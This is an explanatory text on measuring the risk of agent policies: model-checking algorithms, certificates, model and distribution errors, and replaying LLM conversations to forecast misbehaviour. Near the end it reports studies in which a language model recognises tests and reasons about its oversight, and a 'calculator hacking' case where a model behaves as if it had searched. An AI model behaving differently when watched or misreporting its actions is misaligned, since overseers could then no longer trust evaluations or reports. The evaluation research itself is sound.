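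When γ = 1, an evaluator who wants only the average risk and value for one starting distribution can solve one system of equations with the forward method or two with the backward method. The forward method saves little computation, and the backward method also gives the risk of each starting state, which the average hides.

### How value iteration can stop too early

Realistic models can have millions of states, so solving their equations requires software called a *probabilistic model checker*. Well-known ones include PRISM, Storm and mcsta. These programs first check which transitions are possible, ignoring their probabilities, to find states where the probability of reaching the target is exactly 0 or 1. For the remaining states they need a numerical method. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), the most common choice is *value iteration*, because it is fast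 and copes with large models.

Value iteration starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly puts the current numbers into the right-hand side of the equation. If the guess for risk is 0 in every non-terminal state, the numbers after k rounds are the k-step risks ρ_k, which rise towards the true risks. The program usually stops once no number has changed by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.000001, since the previous round.

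This works well for the robot. Under policy 1, the largest change first drops below 0.000001 in round 12. The estimate for wet floor is then 0.1999998, which is wrong only in the seventh decimal.

Value iteration can stop too early, as it does for a robot that waits on a ramp. At each step the robot stays put with probability 0.999999, rolls off and is destroyed with probability 0.0000005, or is collected with probability 0.0000005. It will eventually leave the ramp in one of these two equally likely ways, so its risk is 0.5. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0, and the first round raises it to 0.0000005. That change is smaller than the tolerance, so the program stops and returns 0.0000005 as the risk.

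A small change can mean either that the estimate has nearly converged or that it is converging slowly. In the ramp example, the remaining error is about a million times the latest change. A tolerance of one in a billion would leave an error of about 0.001, and the program would need about six million rounds to meet it. Measuring the change relative to the current estimate doesn't solve the problem. With a relative tolerance of 0.000001, the program would stop after about 693,000 rounds and report a risk near 0.25.

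Value iteration from 0 approaches the risk from below, so stopping early always makes a policy look safer than it is. Starting from 1 would overestimate the risk instead, but the estimate after the first round would be 0.9999995, which is no more useful.

Discounting removes most of this difficulty. With a discount factor γ below 1, the remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the latest change, or 99 times for γ = 0.99. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) explains that undiscounted problems lack this property, which makes it harder to decide when to stop in verification than in most of operations research and reinforcement learning. It adds that implementations used the naive rule for years although it could return arbitrarily wrong results. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration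 for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) credits Haddad and Monmege with a counterexample from the 2010s in which the rule fails however small the tolerance is.

For a model as small as the ramp, one can solve the equation ρ = 0.0000005 + 0.999999ρ directly and get 0.5. Exact fractions also avoid rounding, but they can grow very long in large models.

### Bounds from both sides

*Interval iteration* runs two value iterations side by side, one starting from 0 and one from 1. The first always stays at or below the true risk and the second at or above it. When the two are close together, the true risk must be between them, so the program can stop safely. For policy 1 the first four rounds look like this:

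| Round | Risk from dry floor | Risk from wet floor | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.200 | 0.180 to 0.680 | 0.036 to 0.296 |
| 2 | 0.036 to 0.136 | 0.180 to 0.280 | 0.065 to 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.036 to 0.056 | 0.198 to 0.248 | 0.068 to 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.040 to 0.050 | 0.198 to 0.208 | 0.071 to 0.081 |

The last column weights the bounds by μ, as one would weight the risks themselves. The width of each interval is the probability that the episode is still going, because the lower bound treats every unfinished episode as safe and the upper bound treats it as fatal.

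The upper bound falls only if the agent cannot go on forever. The robot stuck against the door frame would keep its upper bound of 1 in every round, so the search for states with risk 0 has to come first. Interval iteration then converges for any finite chain.

On the ramp, the bounds after one round are 0.0000005 and 0.9999995, which are clearly too far apart for the lower one to be taken as the answer. But interval iteration would need almost 14 million rounds to bring them within 0.000001 of each other. Two later methods try to be faster while keeping the guarantee.

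One is the method in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018). After k steps, the agent has either finished or is still in some undecided state, and its risk from there is at most u, the highest risk of any undecided state. This gives an inequality for u itself. On the ramp, after one step,

u ≤ 0.0000005 + 0.999999u, so u ≤ 0.5

and the same reasoning with the lowest risk gives a lower bound of 0.5. One round is enough. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) has a similar small example, where two-sided iteration takes 682 rounds to reach a precision of 0.000001 and sound value iteration takes one. Both examples are designed to show the method at its best. The original 2018 paper, after experiments on a large set of benchmarks, calls it only "a reasonable alternative" to interval iteration.

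The other method, *optimistic value iteration*, runs ordinary value iteration until it seems to have converged, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and checks the guess. The guess passes if it meets the condition in the lemma of Li, Guo and Guo that no right-hand side is larger than the number guessed for that state. On the ramp, the first estimate is 0.0000005 and the guess might be 0.0000015. The right-hand side is then about 0.000002, which is larger, so the guess fails and the program continues.

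Hartmanns and colleagues compared these and other algorithms in two independent tools, Storm and mcsta, and found that none is best on every model. They recommend optimistic value iteration as a sensible default. Linear programming, another standard approach, is not a safe alternative, because every solver that used ordinary floating-point arithmetic gave wrong results on a simple family of models they constructed.

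To calculate the average value, the program must first find a valid upper bound, however crude, because an expected sum has no natural limit like the maximum of 1 for a probability. Mertens and colleagues have the same problem with expected visits. In a chain with four non-terminal states, they start from upper bounds of 2, 2, 1 and 5. After 23 rounds, the first three intervals are at most 0.001 wide, but the fourth still runs from 4.919 to 5.000 because the chain stays in that state with probability 0.8 at each step.

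Model checkers also usually require that rewards are not negative, but the robot gets a reward of 10 for a delivery and −0.6 for each step. One can calculate the two parts separately and subtract. Policy 1 delivers with probability 0.928 and takes 1.4 steps on average, so its average value is 10 × 0.928 − 0.6 × 1.4 = 8.44. The lower bound on the delivery probability and the upper bound on the average number of steps together give a lower bound on the value.

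### Who checks the software

A sound algorithm can still give a wrong answer if the proof, the code or the arithmetic has a mistake. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration contains a small omission that shows up on only 1 of 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. They also found that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards never converges on some inputs.

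Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds each result to the nearest number the computer can store, so a computed lower bound may end up slightly above the true value. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents this.

Kohlen and colleagues wrote an implementation of interval iteration that does this, and used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove its bounds correct down to the low-level code. On 49 benchmark instances with 1 million to 100 million states, it was about as fast as two unverified implementations, although people usually expect verified software to be slow. It always brought its bounds within 0.000001 of each other. The proof does not cover the steps that read in and prepare the model.

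Another approach is to check each of the program's answers instead of verifying the program itself. For each answer, the program must supply a *certificate*, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can use to confirm the result. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops such certificates for both risk and expected reward.

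The certificate for an upper bound on risk is a number for each state, and the checker runs the same test as in optimistic value iteration. In the previous section, the claimed risks for policy 1 of 0.05 from dry floor and 0.21 from wet floor passed this test.

A lower bound has to pass two checks. The first is that no claimed number is larger than the right-hand side of its equation. This isn't enough by itself, because the robot stuck against the door frame would pass with a claimed risk of 1. The certificate therefore also has to give each state with a positive claimed risk a finite distance to a fatal state, and the checker confirms that from each of these states some possible move leads to a state whose distance is at least one step shorter. The stuck robot fails this second check because it has no such move.

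For policy 1, the claimed lower bounds are 0.035 from dry floor and 0.195 from wet floor, with distances of 2 and 1. The right-hand sides are 0.20 × 0.195 = 0.039 and 0.18 + 0.50 × 0.035 = 0.1975, both larger than the claimed bounds. The distances are also right, since the robot can fall directly from wet floor and can reach wet floor from dry floor. Weighting the lower and upper bounds by μ puts the average risk between 0.067 and 0.082, which a reader can confirm without solving any equations.

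Chatterjee and colleagues extended Storm to produce certificates and wrote a checker, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. With a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per run, they obtained certified results for 396 of 447 benchmark instances, using either an exact method or a version of interval iteration. Producing a certificate usually took less than twice as long as the calculation without one for the exact method, and 1.5 to 4 times as long for interval iteration. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than 10 million usually ran out of time. The checker needed a few seconds for 100,000 states and up to about 30 seconds for a million.

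Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates in these tests. Most of the results were probably very close to correct, since a rounding error in the last digit is enough to make a certificate invalid. But checking the certificates also exposed programming errors in the new code, so they are worth checking even when the algorithm is correct in theory.

### When the model is wrong

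All these guarantees apply only to the model. If the real robot falls more often on wet floor than the model assumes, the certified average risk of 0.072 is correct for the model but may be too low for the robot.

Suppose the true probability of a fall on wet floor under policy 1 is 0.20 instead of 0.18, and the probability of delivery there is 0.30 instead of 0.32. The expected visits stay the same, because neither change affects how often the robot moves between the floors. The average risk rises to 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.080. The error of 0.02 in the model changes the average risk by only 0.008, because the average episode contains 0.4 steps on wet floor.

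In general, if a correction changes the transition probabilities from P to P′, the average risk changes by

Σ_s d(s) Σ_s′ (P′(s′ | s) − P(s′ | s)) ρ′(s′)

where d is the expected number of visits in the old model and ρ′ the risk in the corrected one. The formula is exact, even for large errors. It says that an error matters in proportion to how often the agent visits the state, how large the error is, and how much the risks of the affected next states differ. If the extra 0.02 had come from the chance of returning to dry floor instead of from deliveries, the average risk would have been 0.0796. This is slightly less than 0.080, because returning to dry floor carries some risk of its own.

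In the robot example, the average risk is most sensitive to the table's entry for falls on dry floor, which the model sets to zero. If the robot in fact falls there with probability 0.02 per step, the average risk of policy 1 rises by 1.0 × 0.02, to 0.092. This increase is two and a half times what the same error on wet floor would cause. A modeller who carefully measured the slippery parts of the building and entered zero for the rest may have put the effort in the wrong place.

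States where the agent stays for a long time are worse. The robot on the ramp is expected to spend a million steps there. If its chance of rolling off is 0.0000006 per step rather than 0.0000005, and its chance of being collected is correspondingly lower, its risk is 0.6 rather than 0.5. We could not tell these two probabilities apart with any realistic amount of data.

An error can also change which policy looks safer. Suppose wet floor is more slippery than the model assumes, so that the probability of a fall there is higher by e under both policies, at the expense of deliveries. The average risks become

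policy 1: 0.072 + 0.4e

policy 2: 0.060 + 0.75e

Policy 2 is more sensitive because it spends more time on wet floor, and it becomes the riskier of the two once e exceeds about 0.034. The error could plausibly be that large. If the operator had estimated the 0.18 from 36 falls in 200 steps on wet floor, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.23. This uncertainty alone means the average risk of policy 1 could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.09, so it hardly matters whether the software is accurate to three decimal places or six.

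### A range instead of a single number

If the modeller knows the probabilities only roughly, the model can contain ranges instead of exact values. Givan, Leach and Dean called such models *bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* in 2000, and they are also commonly called *interval MDPs*. *Robust MDPs* are more general, since their uncertain probabilities may come from any specified set. Evaluating a policy then gives its lowest and highest possible risk.

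Suppose the operator is willing to commit to these ranges for policy 1:

| Robot is on | Delivery | Dry floor next | Wet floor next | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry floor | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0 |
| wet floor | 0.27 to 0.37 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0 | 0.15 to 0.21 |

To find the highest risk, imagine an opponent who picks the probabilities in each state, within the ranges, to make a fall as likely as possible. The opponent's best approach is to put as much probability as possible on the riskiest next state, then on the second riskiest, and so on. On wet floor this means 0.21 for a fall. At least 0.27 has to go to delivery, so 0.52 is left for returning to dry floor. On dry floor the opponent sends the robot to wet floor with probability 0.25. The equations are

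ρ(wet) = 0.21 + 0.52 × ρ(dry)

ρ(dry) = 0.25 × ρ(wet)

which give 0.241 from wet floor and 0.060 from dry floor, and an average risk of 0.097. An opponent who wants to make the robot as safe as possible would choose 0.15 for a fall, 0.37 for delivery and 0.48 for returning to dry floor, and would send the robot from dry to wet floor with probability 0.15. The average risk is then 0.052. The same procedure gives a range of 8.14 to 8.70 for the average value.

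In this example the order of the next states is obvious. In a larger model it depends on the risks, which are not yet known, so the program sorts the next states again in every round of value iteration.

Because the opponent chooses separately in each state, the same choices are the worst for every starting state. One can therefore calculate the highest risk for each state first and then average, for any μ. But separate choices can also make the range too wide. If a miscalibrated floor sensor is the only source of error, the two floors may never be at their worst together, and the true range would then be narrower than 0.052 to 0.097.

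The ranges are only as good as the evidence for them. The table in this example gives a fall on dry floor a probability of zero, so the opponent can never make the robot fall there. Someone who is unsure about that zero has to replace it with a range too. With a range of 0 to 0.01, and the other ranges unchanged, the highest average risk rises from 0.097 to 0.104.

### When the policy is a neural network

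So far each policy has been a short table, but modern controllers are often neural networks that take continuous measurements such as position and speed. The number of possible states is then infinite, so no program can write down an equation for each one. Evaluators can instead estimate the risk from simulated episodes or look for an upper bound on it by *abstraction*, which means grouping similar states into a finite number of cells.

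The states within a cell may have different probabilities for what happens next. As with the ranges above, the abstraction lets an opponent choose which state in the cell the agent is in. The highest risk the opponent can achieve is an upper bound on the true risk, provided the opponent's choices cover everything that could happen from any state in the cell.

Such a bound can be far too high if the cells are large. For example, if dry and wet floor are merged into a single cell called "floor", the opponent can declare at every step under policy 1 that the robot is on wet floor, where it falls with probability 0.18 and stays in the cell with probability 0.50. The equation is ρ(floor) = 0.18 + 0.50 × ρ(floor), so the bound is 0.36. This bound is valid, but it is five times the average risk of 0.072, and even from wet floor the true risk is only 0.20. The bound is so high because the merged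 cell omits the fact that the robot never takes two steps in a row on wet floor in the real model. Smaller cells give better bounds but require many more equations.

If the policy is a neural network, it is also hard to work out what it can do across a whole cell, especially if it gives probabilities for several actions, because these can differ from point to point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, avoid this problem by dividing the continuous state space into cells before training and training the policy on the cells rather than on individual states. They can then find the policy's action probabilities for a whole cell by running the network, without analysing its inner workings. They use these probabilities to build a finite MDP, then use a probabilistic model checker to calculate two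 kinds of upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Yang and colleagues report tighter bounds over longer periods than the best earlier method, with less computation. However, the policy has to be trained in this way from the start, so an operator can't use the method to find out how safe a finished network is. The method also relies on a description of how the system moves, and an error in that description affects the bound just as it affects the robot's average risk.

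## Choosing the distribution of starting states

The average risks of 0.072 and 0.060 depend on the robot's log, in which 20% of episodes start on a wet floor. If w is the share of wet starts, the average risk is 0.04 + 0.16w under policy 1 and 0.05 + 0.05w under policy 2. The two risks are equal at w = 1/11, or about 9%, so policy 1 is safer when the share is below that and policy 2 is safer when it is above.

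The share of episodes that start on wet floor can also determine whether a policy is acceptable. An operator who tolerates an average risk of up to 0.08 can use policy 1 if the share is 20%, but not if it is 30%. Geibel points out that under such a constraint, even the best policy may depend on the starting distribution.

### What the weights can stand for

The table shows the robot's average risk for four common choices of weights. The 70% for training is an invented figure that assumes the trainer wants the robot to practise on wet floors.

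| Weights | Share of wet starts | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in use | 0.20 | 0.072 | 0.060 |
| Equal weight on each state | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.075 |
| Resets in training | 0.70 | 0.152 | 0.085 |
| Hard starts only | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

Equal weights need no data and leave no state out. Geibel used them in experiments on randomly generated MDPs with 2 to 50 states, which is reasonable because nobody will operate those systems, so no real frequencies exist. But the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the model has separate states for dry carpet and dry tiles, the share of wet starts drops from 1/2 to 1/3 and the average risk of policy 1 drops from 0.120 to 0.093, even though the robot and the building are the same.

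Reliability engineers prefer the frequencies expected in real use, which they call an *operational profile*. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to determine one. Slides by Musa (1999) give the example of a system that handles calls, whose operations include answered voice calls without a pager (18%), unanswered ones (17%) and faxes (15%). When the weights come from an operational profile, the average risk is the fraction of real episodes that end in a catastrophe. Testers can estimate this fraction directly if they generate each test case with the probability it has in operation, a condition stated in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

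Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses an old study of nine large IBM software products to illustrate why frequencies matter. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

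The drawback of using an operational profile is that testers have to know it, which is difficult or even impossible before a program's release, according to *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013). The paper adds that a testing plan that is best for one profile can be quite bad for another. Profiles also differ between users. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions resemble the first test nine times out of ten can expect about 87% correct answers, and someone with the opposite mix about 59%, so a single reliability figure for the model would mislead at least one of them.

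Training resets serve a different purpose from the starting states in an evaluation, so an evaluator has reason not to reuse them, even though the simulator already produces them. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. Training starts from a distribution μ, although the final policy may only have to perform well from one particular state. For each state, take the share of time that an optimal policy spends there and divide it by the probability that training starts there. The largest of these ratios measures how badly μ covers the states that an optimal policy visits. For one of the algorithms, the number of steps that guarantees a good policy grows with the square of this ratio. A trainer therefore has good reason to start the robot often in states where it rarely starts in use, and the average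 risk over those starts doesn't predict the robot's average risk in use.

Deliberately hard starts are the best choice for finding faults. Zhao compares this to a driving lesson, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner gets wrong. A driving test has to resemble ordinary driving more closely, because its purpose is to decide whether the learner is good enough. An engineer can use the robot's 0.20 from wet starts to decide where to look for faults, but an operator who took it for the rate of falls in use would be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

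### Hidden features as part of the start

Some things that affect the risk are invisible to the agent, such as how well the robot's tyres grip or whether the driver in the next lane intends to yield. The evaluator can include such features in the state and let μ cover their possible values. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes tasks whose hidden parameters are drawn at random at the start and stay fixed until the next task. For any given values of these parameters, the task is an ordinary MDP. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) likewise treats the "context" of an episode as part of its starting state. In the framework of *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context may be hidden or visible, and it may influence where the episode starts.

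Suppose one robot in five has worn tyres, which make it more likely to skid from dry floor onto wet floor and more likely to fall there. Under policy 1, both kinds of robot return from wet to dry floor with probability 0.50 as before, and the remaining probability is assigned to deliveries.

| Tyres | Share of robots | Dry floor to wet floor | Fall on wet floor | Risk from dry floor | Risk from wet floor |
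|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.021 | 0.130 |
| worn | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.184 | 0.512 |

There are now four starting states. If tyre wear is independent of the starting floor, the probability that a robot has worn tyres and starts on wet floor is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the other three probabilities are calculated the same way. Weighting the four risks by these probabilities gives an average risk of 0.084.

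The original model gave 0.072, although its transition probabilities are exactly the averages of the ones here (0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20 for reaching wet floor, and 0.18 for a fall). Averaging the probabilities of each step loses the information that the robots most likely to fall on wet floor also go there most often. Someone who estimates one table from a log of many robots can make this mistake without noticing.

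The controller doesn't need to detect the tyres for this calculation. It chooses its actions by floor, and the tyres only change what happens next. (If the controller adapts to the grip during an episode, its memory also has to be part of the state.)

The method fully covers a feature only if the feature stays fixed during the episode. In an example from *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), the mass of a robot's load is constant, but the friction of the terrain changes as the robot drives. Friction then needs its own transition probabilities, because μ supplies only its first value. The same is true of another driver's intention to yield if the driver changes their mind. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which is about agents that work with an unfamiliar partner, therefore includes a rule for how the hidden parameter changes during an episode.

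### When the distribution is wrong

Suppose the operator evaluates policy 1 in a dry season, when only 5% of episodes start on a wet floor. If that share later rises to 30%, the average risk rises from 0.048 to 0.088. Two bounds limit how large such a change can be.

Write μ for the old distribution and μ′ for the new one. The change in average risk is

ρ(μ′) − ρ(μ) = Σ_s (μ′(s) − μ(s)) ρ(s)

Some states gain probability and others lose it, and the total gain equals the total loss. This amount is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, TV = ½ Σ_s |μ′(s) − μ(s)|. In the worst case all of it moves from the safest state to the riskiest one, so

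|ρ(μ′) − ρ(μ)| ≤ TV × (highest ρ(s) − lowest ρ(s))

For the robot, this bound is 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.04. The risk changed by exactly this amount because, with only two starting states, any probability that leaves the safest state has to go to the riskiest. The same bound applies to the value, which can change by at most 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45 and falls by that amount, from 8.71 to 8.26.

This bound requires some knowledge of the individual risks. An evaluator who knows only that they average 0.048 has to assume they could range from 0 to 1, and the bound on the change becomes 0.25.

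The other bound needs only the old average. It comes from multiplying and dividing each term by μ(s):

ρ(μ′) = Σ_s (μ′(s) / μ(s)) × μ(s) ρ(s) ≤ max_s (μ′(s) / μ(s)) × ρ(μ)

The ratio is largest for wet floor, at 0.30/0.05 = 6, so the new average risk is at most 6 × 0.048 = 0.288. This is more than three times the true value of 0.088, and higher than the risk of 0.20 from the worst start. The bound is loose because it multiplies the whole average by 6, as if every fall came from an episode that started on wet floor, when dry starts contribute 0.038 of the 0.048. If dry starts carried no risk, the old average would be 0.01, the new one would be 0.06, and the bound would be exact.

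The density ratio is more useful than total variation when catastrophes are rare. If the old average risk is one in a million, a density ratio of at most 6 limits the new average risk to six in a million. If we don't know the risk from each starting state, total variation would still allow the average risk to rise by 0.25.

The ratio also depends on the direction of the change. If the share of wet starts falls from 30% to 5%, the ratio is only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. An evaluator who is unsure about μ therefore gets a better guarantee by giving uncommon starts too much weight than too little. With equal weights, the ratio can't exceed the number of states, as *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes. For the robot, this limits the average risk to 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 for any mix of wet and dry starts. The paper also notes that the ratio is finite only if the old distribution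 includes every start that is possible under the new one.

The density-ratio step works for any quantity that can't be negative. This excludes a policy's value if rewards can be negative, but includes how far that value falls short of an optimal policy's. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) uses the step to extend a guarantee about this shortfall from one starting distribution to another.

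### Reweighting old results

If the old results record each episode's starting state s, one can calculate the new average instead of bounding it. Each episode gets the weight μ′(s)/μ(s).

Suppose the dry-season test of policy 1 had 1,000 episodes, with 38 falls in 950 dry starts and 10 falls in 50 wet starts. A fall after a dry start now counts 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 times and a fall after a wet start 6 times:

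(38 × 0.74 + 10 × 6) / 1,000 = (28 + 60) / 1,000 = 0.088

No new episodes were necessary. (Testers can also use these weights to save simulation, by starting more often in risky states on purpose and correcting for it afterwards.)

This estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 fresh episodes with 30% wet starts. Its standard error is about 0.018, which is twice as large. Two thirds of the result comes from ten falls, and if there had happened to be 13, the estimate would have been 0.106.

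Reweighting fails for starts that are missing from the old test. Suppose the robot moves to a building where 70% of episodes start on dry floor, 20% on wet floor and 10% on an icy loading dock. The weight for the dock would be 0.10 divided by zero, and there are no old episodes to apply it to. The dry and wet starts contribute 0.028 + 0.040 = 0.068 to the average risk. The dock adds between 0 and 0.10, so the average risk may be anywhere from 0.068 to 0.168. A program that sums the reweighted falls would report 0.068, which assumes that the robot never falls when it starts on the dock.

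A milder version of this problem occurs when starting states are labeled too coarsely. "Wet floor" may have meant a few drops in the old log but may mean a flood in the new building. Language models are especially sensitive to such differences. Zhao cites experiments in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If a log recorded only the question and not the format, reweighting the questions could not correct for a change of format.

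### Reactors, cars and robots

Nuclear engineers have long faced a version of this problem. A British nuclear plant needs an estimate of the probability that its protection system will fail to shut down the reactor when necessary. For the computer-based system at Sizewell B, testers simulated 5,000 incidents, or *demands*, to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001 per demand. The usual statistical method assumes that each class of incident makes up the same share of demands in the test as at the plant.

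Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate what happens when the test mix doesn't match real demands. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes without failure. If the test mix is right, the failure probability is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. But only six tests, or 0.2%, belong to the rarest class. If this class makes up 10.2% of real demands, the density ratio is 51, and the bound rises to 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, still 40 times the original. At 95% confidence, six passes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 0.39 in that class, which matters much more if the class makes up 10.2% of demands than if it makes up 0.2%.

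The remedy takes few extra tests if the testers apply it in advance. If they run 300 extra tests in the rare class, the bound in the bad case is 0.0022. If they run 300 in every class, the original bound of 0.001 still holds despite any error of up to 0.1 in a class's share.

Self-driving cars have far more possible starting states, and a list of scenarios isn't enough without their probabilities. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) define the remaining risk of a car or robot as an average over a distribution of scenarios and propose to prove that it is below a limit. They mention limits of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. How meaningful such a limit is depends on the mix of hours or items used to calculate the average.

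To justify the distribution, He and colleagues divide the features of the environment into two types. "Naturalistic" features, such as the weather, hardly depend on what the car does, so recorded frequencies can approximate future ones. They also count the behaviour of surrounding traffic as naturalistic and would model it from data on ordinary driving. "Adversarial" features respond to the system, as when a person tries to defeat its safety measures. For these, He and colleagues recommend assuming the worst behaviour that is still reasonable.

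The treatment of traffic is the weakest part of Popov and colleagues' scheme. Their road model takes its rates from recordings of human drivers. These recordings may not contain the situations that an automated car causes, because other drivers react to a car that brakes early or hesitates at junctions. Popov and colleagues warn that a simulated environment that differs from the real one can lead to underestimating the risk. Their article describes a research programme and doesn't contain a finished safety case for any vehicle.

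### Replaying real conversations

For a language model, a starting state can be a conversation ending with the user's latest message, and the episode can be as short as the next reply. The outcome to count is usually a misbehaviour rather than a catastrophe, but its rate is still an average over starting states.

In the largest study of such starts, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model. They cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, let the new model write the next reply, and had another model check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they measured how often the same kinds of misbehaviour occurred in real use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026.

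OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are a deliberately hard set of starting states, made up of real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. They cover only disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one version to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7. For extremist content, the Challenging Prompts produced no failures in any version, while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

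Replay did less well against a simple forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. Replay's forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

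Williams and colleagues then checked whether the errors came from the starting states. They had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own deployment. Those starting states come from the right distribution, so any remaining error must come from the replay environment, for example from tools that work differently. They found that the environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error from using the older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. For these models, then, the starting states in older conversations were fairly representative of those in later ones. This may not hold for a model with new abilities, because people will bring it tasks that the old logs don't contain.

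The logs were also incomplete. They excluded business customers, programmers' direct access to the model, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. The forecasts are averages over the remaining traffic, and reweighting it can't restore the missing groups.

Outside researchers can't see private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat replay still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons, which is clearly better than chance but not accurate enough to base a release decision on.

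Agents that use tools are harder to replay because the starting state includes files, programs and network services. For about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its coding agent Codex, Williams and colleagues restored the code as it was at the time and had a language model imitate the tools. Another model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time with all these aids, about the rate expected from guessing, and 11.6% of the time without them.

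*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a method that takes fewer resources. It gives the new model the recorded tool results from past investigations and compares the model's conclusions with the old ones. This works as long as the new model's tool calls request the same information. If it calls a different tool, there is no recorded result to give it.

### Starts that look like tests

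Another problem with hand-written tests is that the model may recognise them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify finished runs as real use or evaluations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), recognition has already influenced the results of tests that judge a model's alignment by its behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about the process overseeing it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. A separate monitor flagged such reasoning as affecting the model's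 decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations.

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a request in a test and the same request from a user are different starting states. A set of recognisable tests gives the second state probability zero. As with the icy loading dock, reweighting the test results cannot recover the rate in real use, even if the requests appear in the right proportions. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, since all three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

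## What an average over starting states leaves out

Even with an exact model and the right starting distribution, a policy can do well on average and still do badly from a particular starting state. Suppose the operator allows an average risk of at most 0.10. Policy 1 meets this limit with an average risk of 0.072, but a robot that starts on wet floor falls with probability 0.20, twice the limit. The average is low only because four out of five episodes start on dry floor.

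### Three ways to apply a limit

The operator can apply the limit of 0.10 to the average risk, to the risk from every start, or to something in between. For the version in between, take the riskiest starts until they make up a chosen share of all episodes, and average the risk over those. For the worst half of policy 1's episodes, this means all the wet starts (20% of episodes) and enough dry starts to supply the other 30%:

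(0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.04) / 0.5 = 0.104

| Risk, averaged over | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| all starts | 0.072 | 0.060 |
| the worst half | 0.104 | 0.070 |
| the worst 30% | 0.147 | 0.083 |
| the worst start only | 0.200 | 0.100 |

Policy 2 meets the limit in every row, though only just in the last. Policy 1 meets it only on average.

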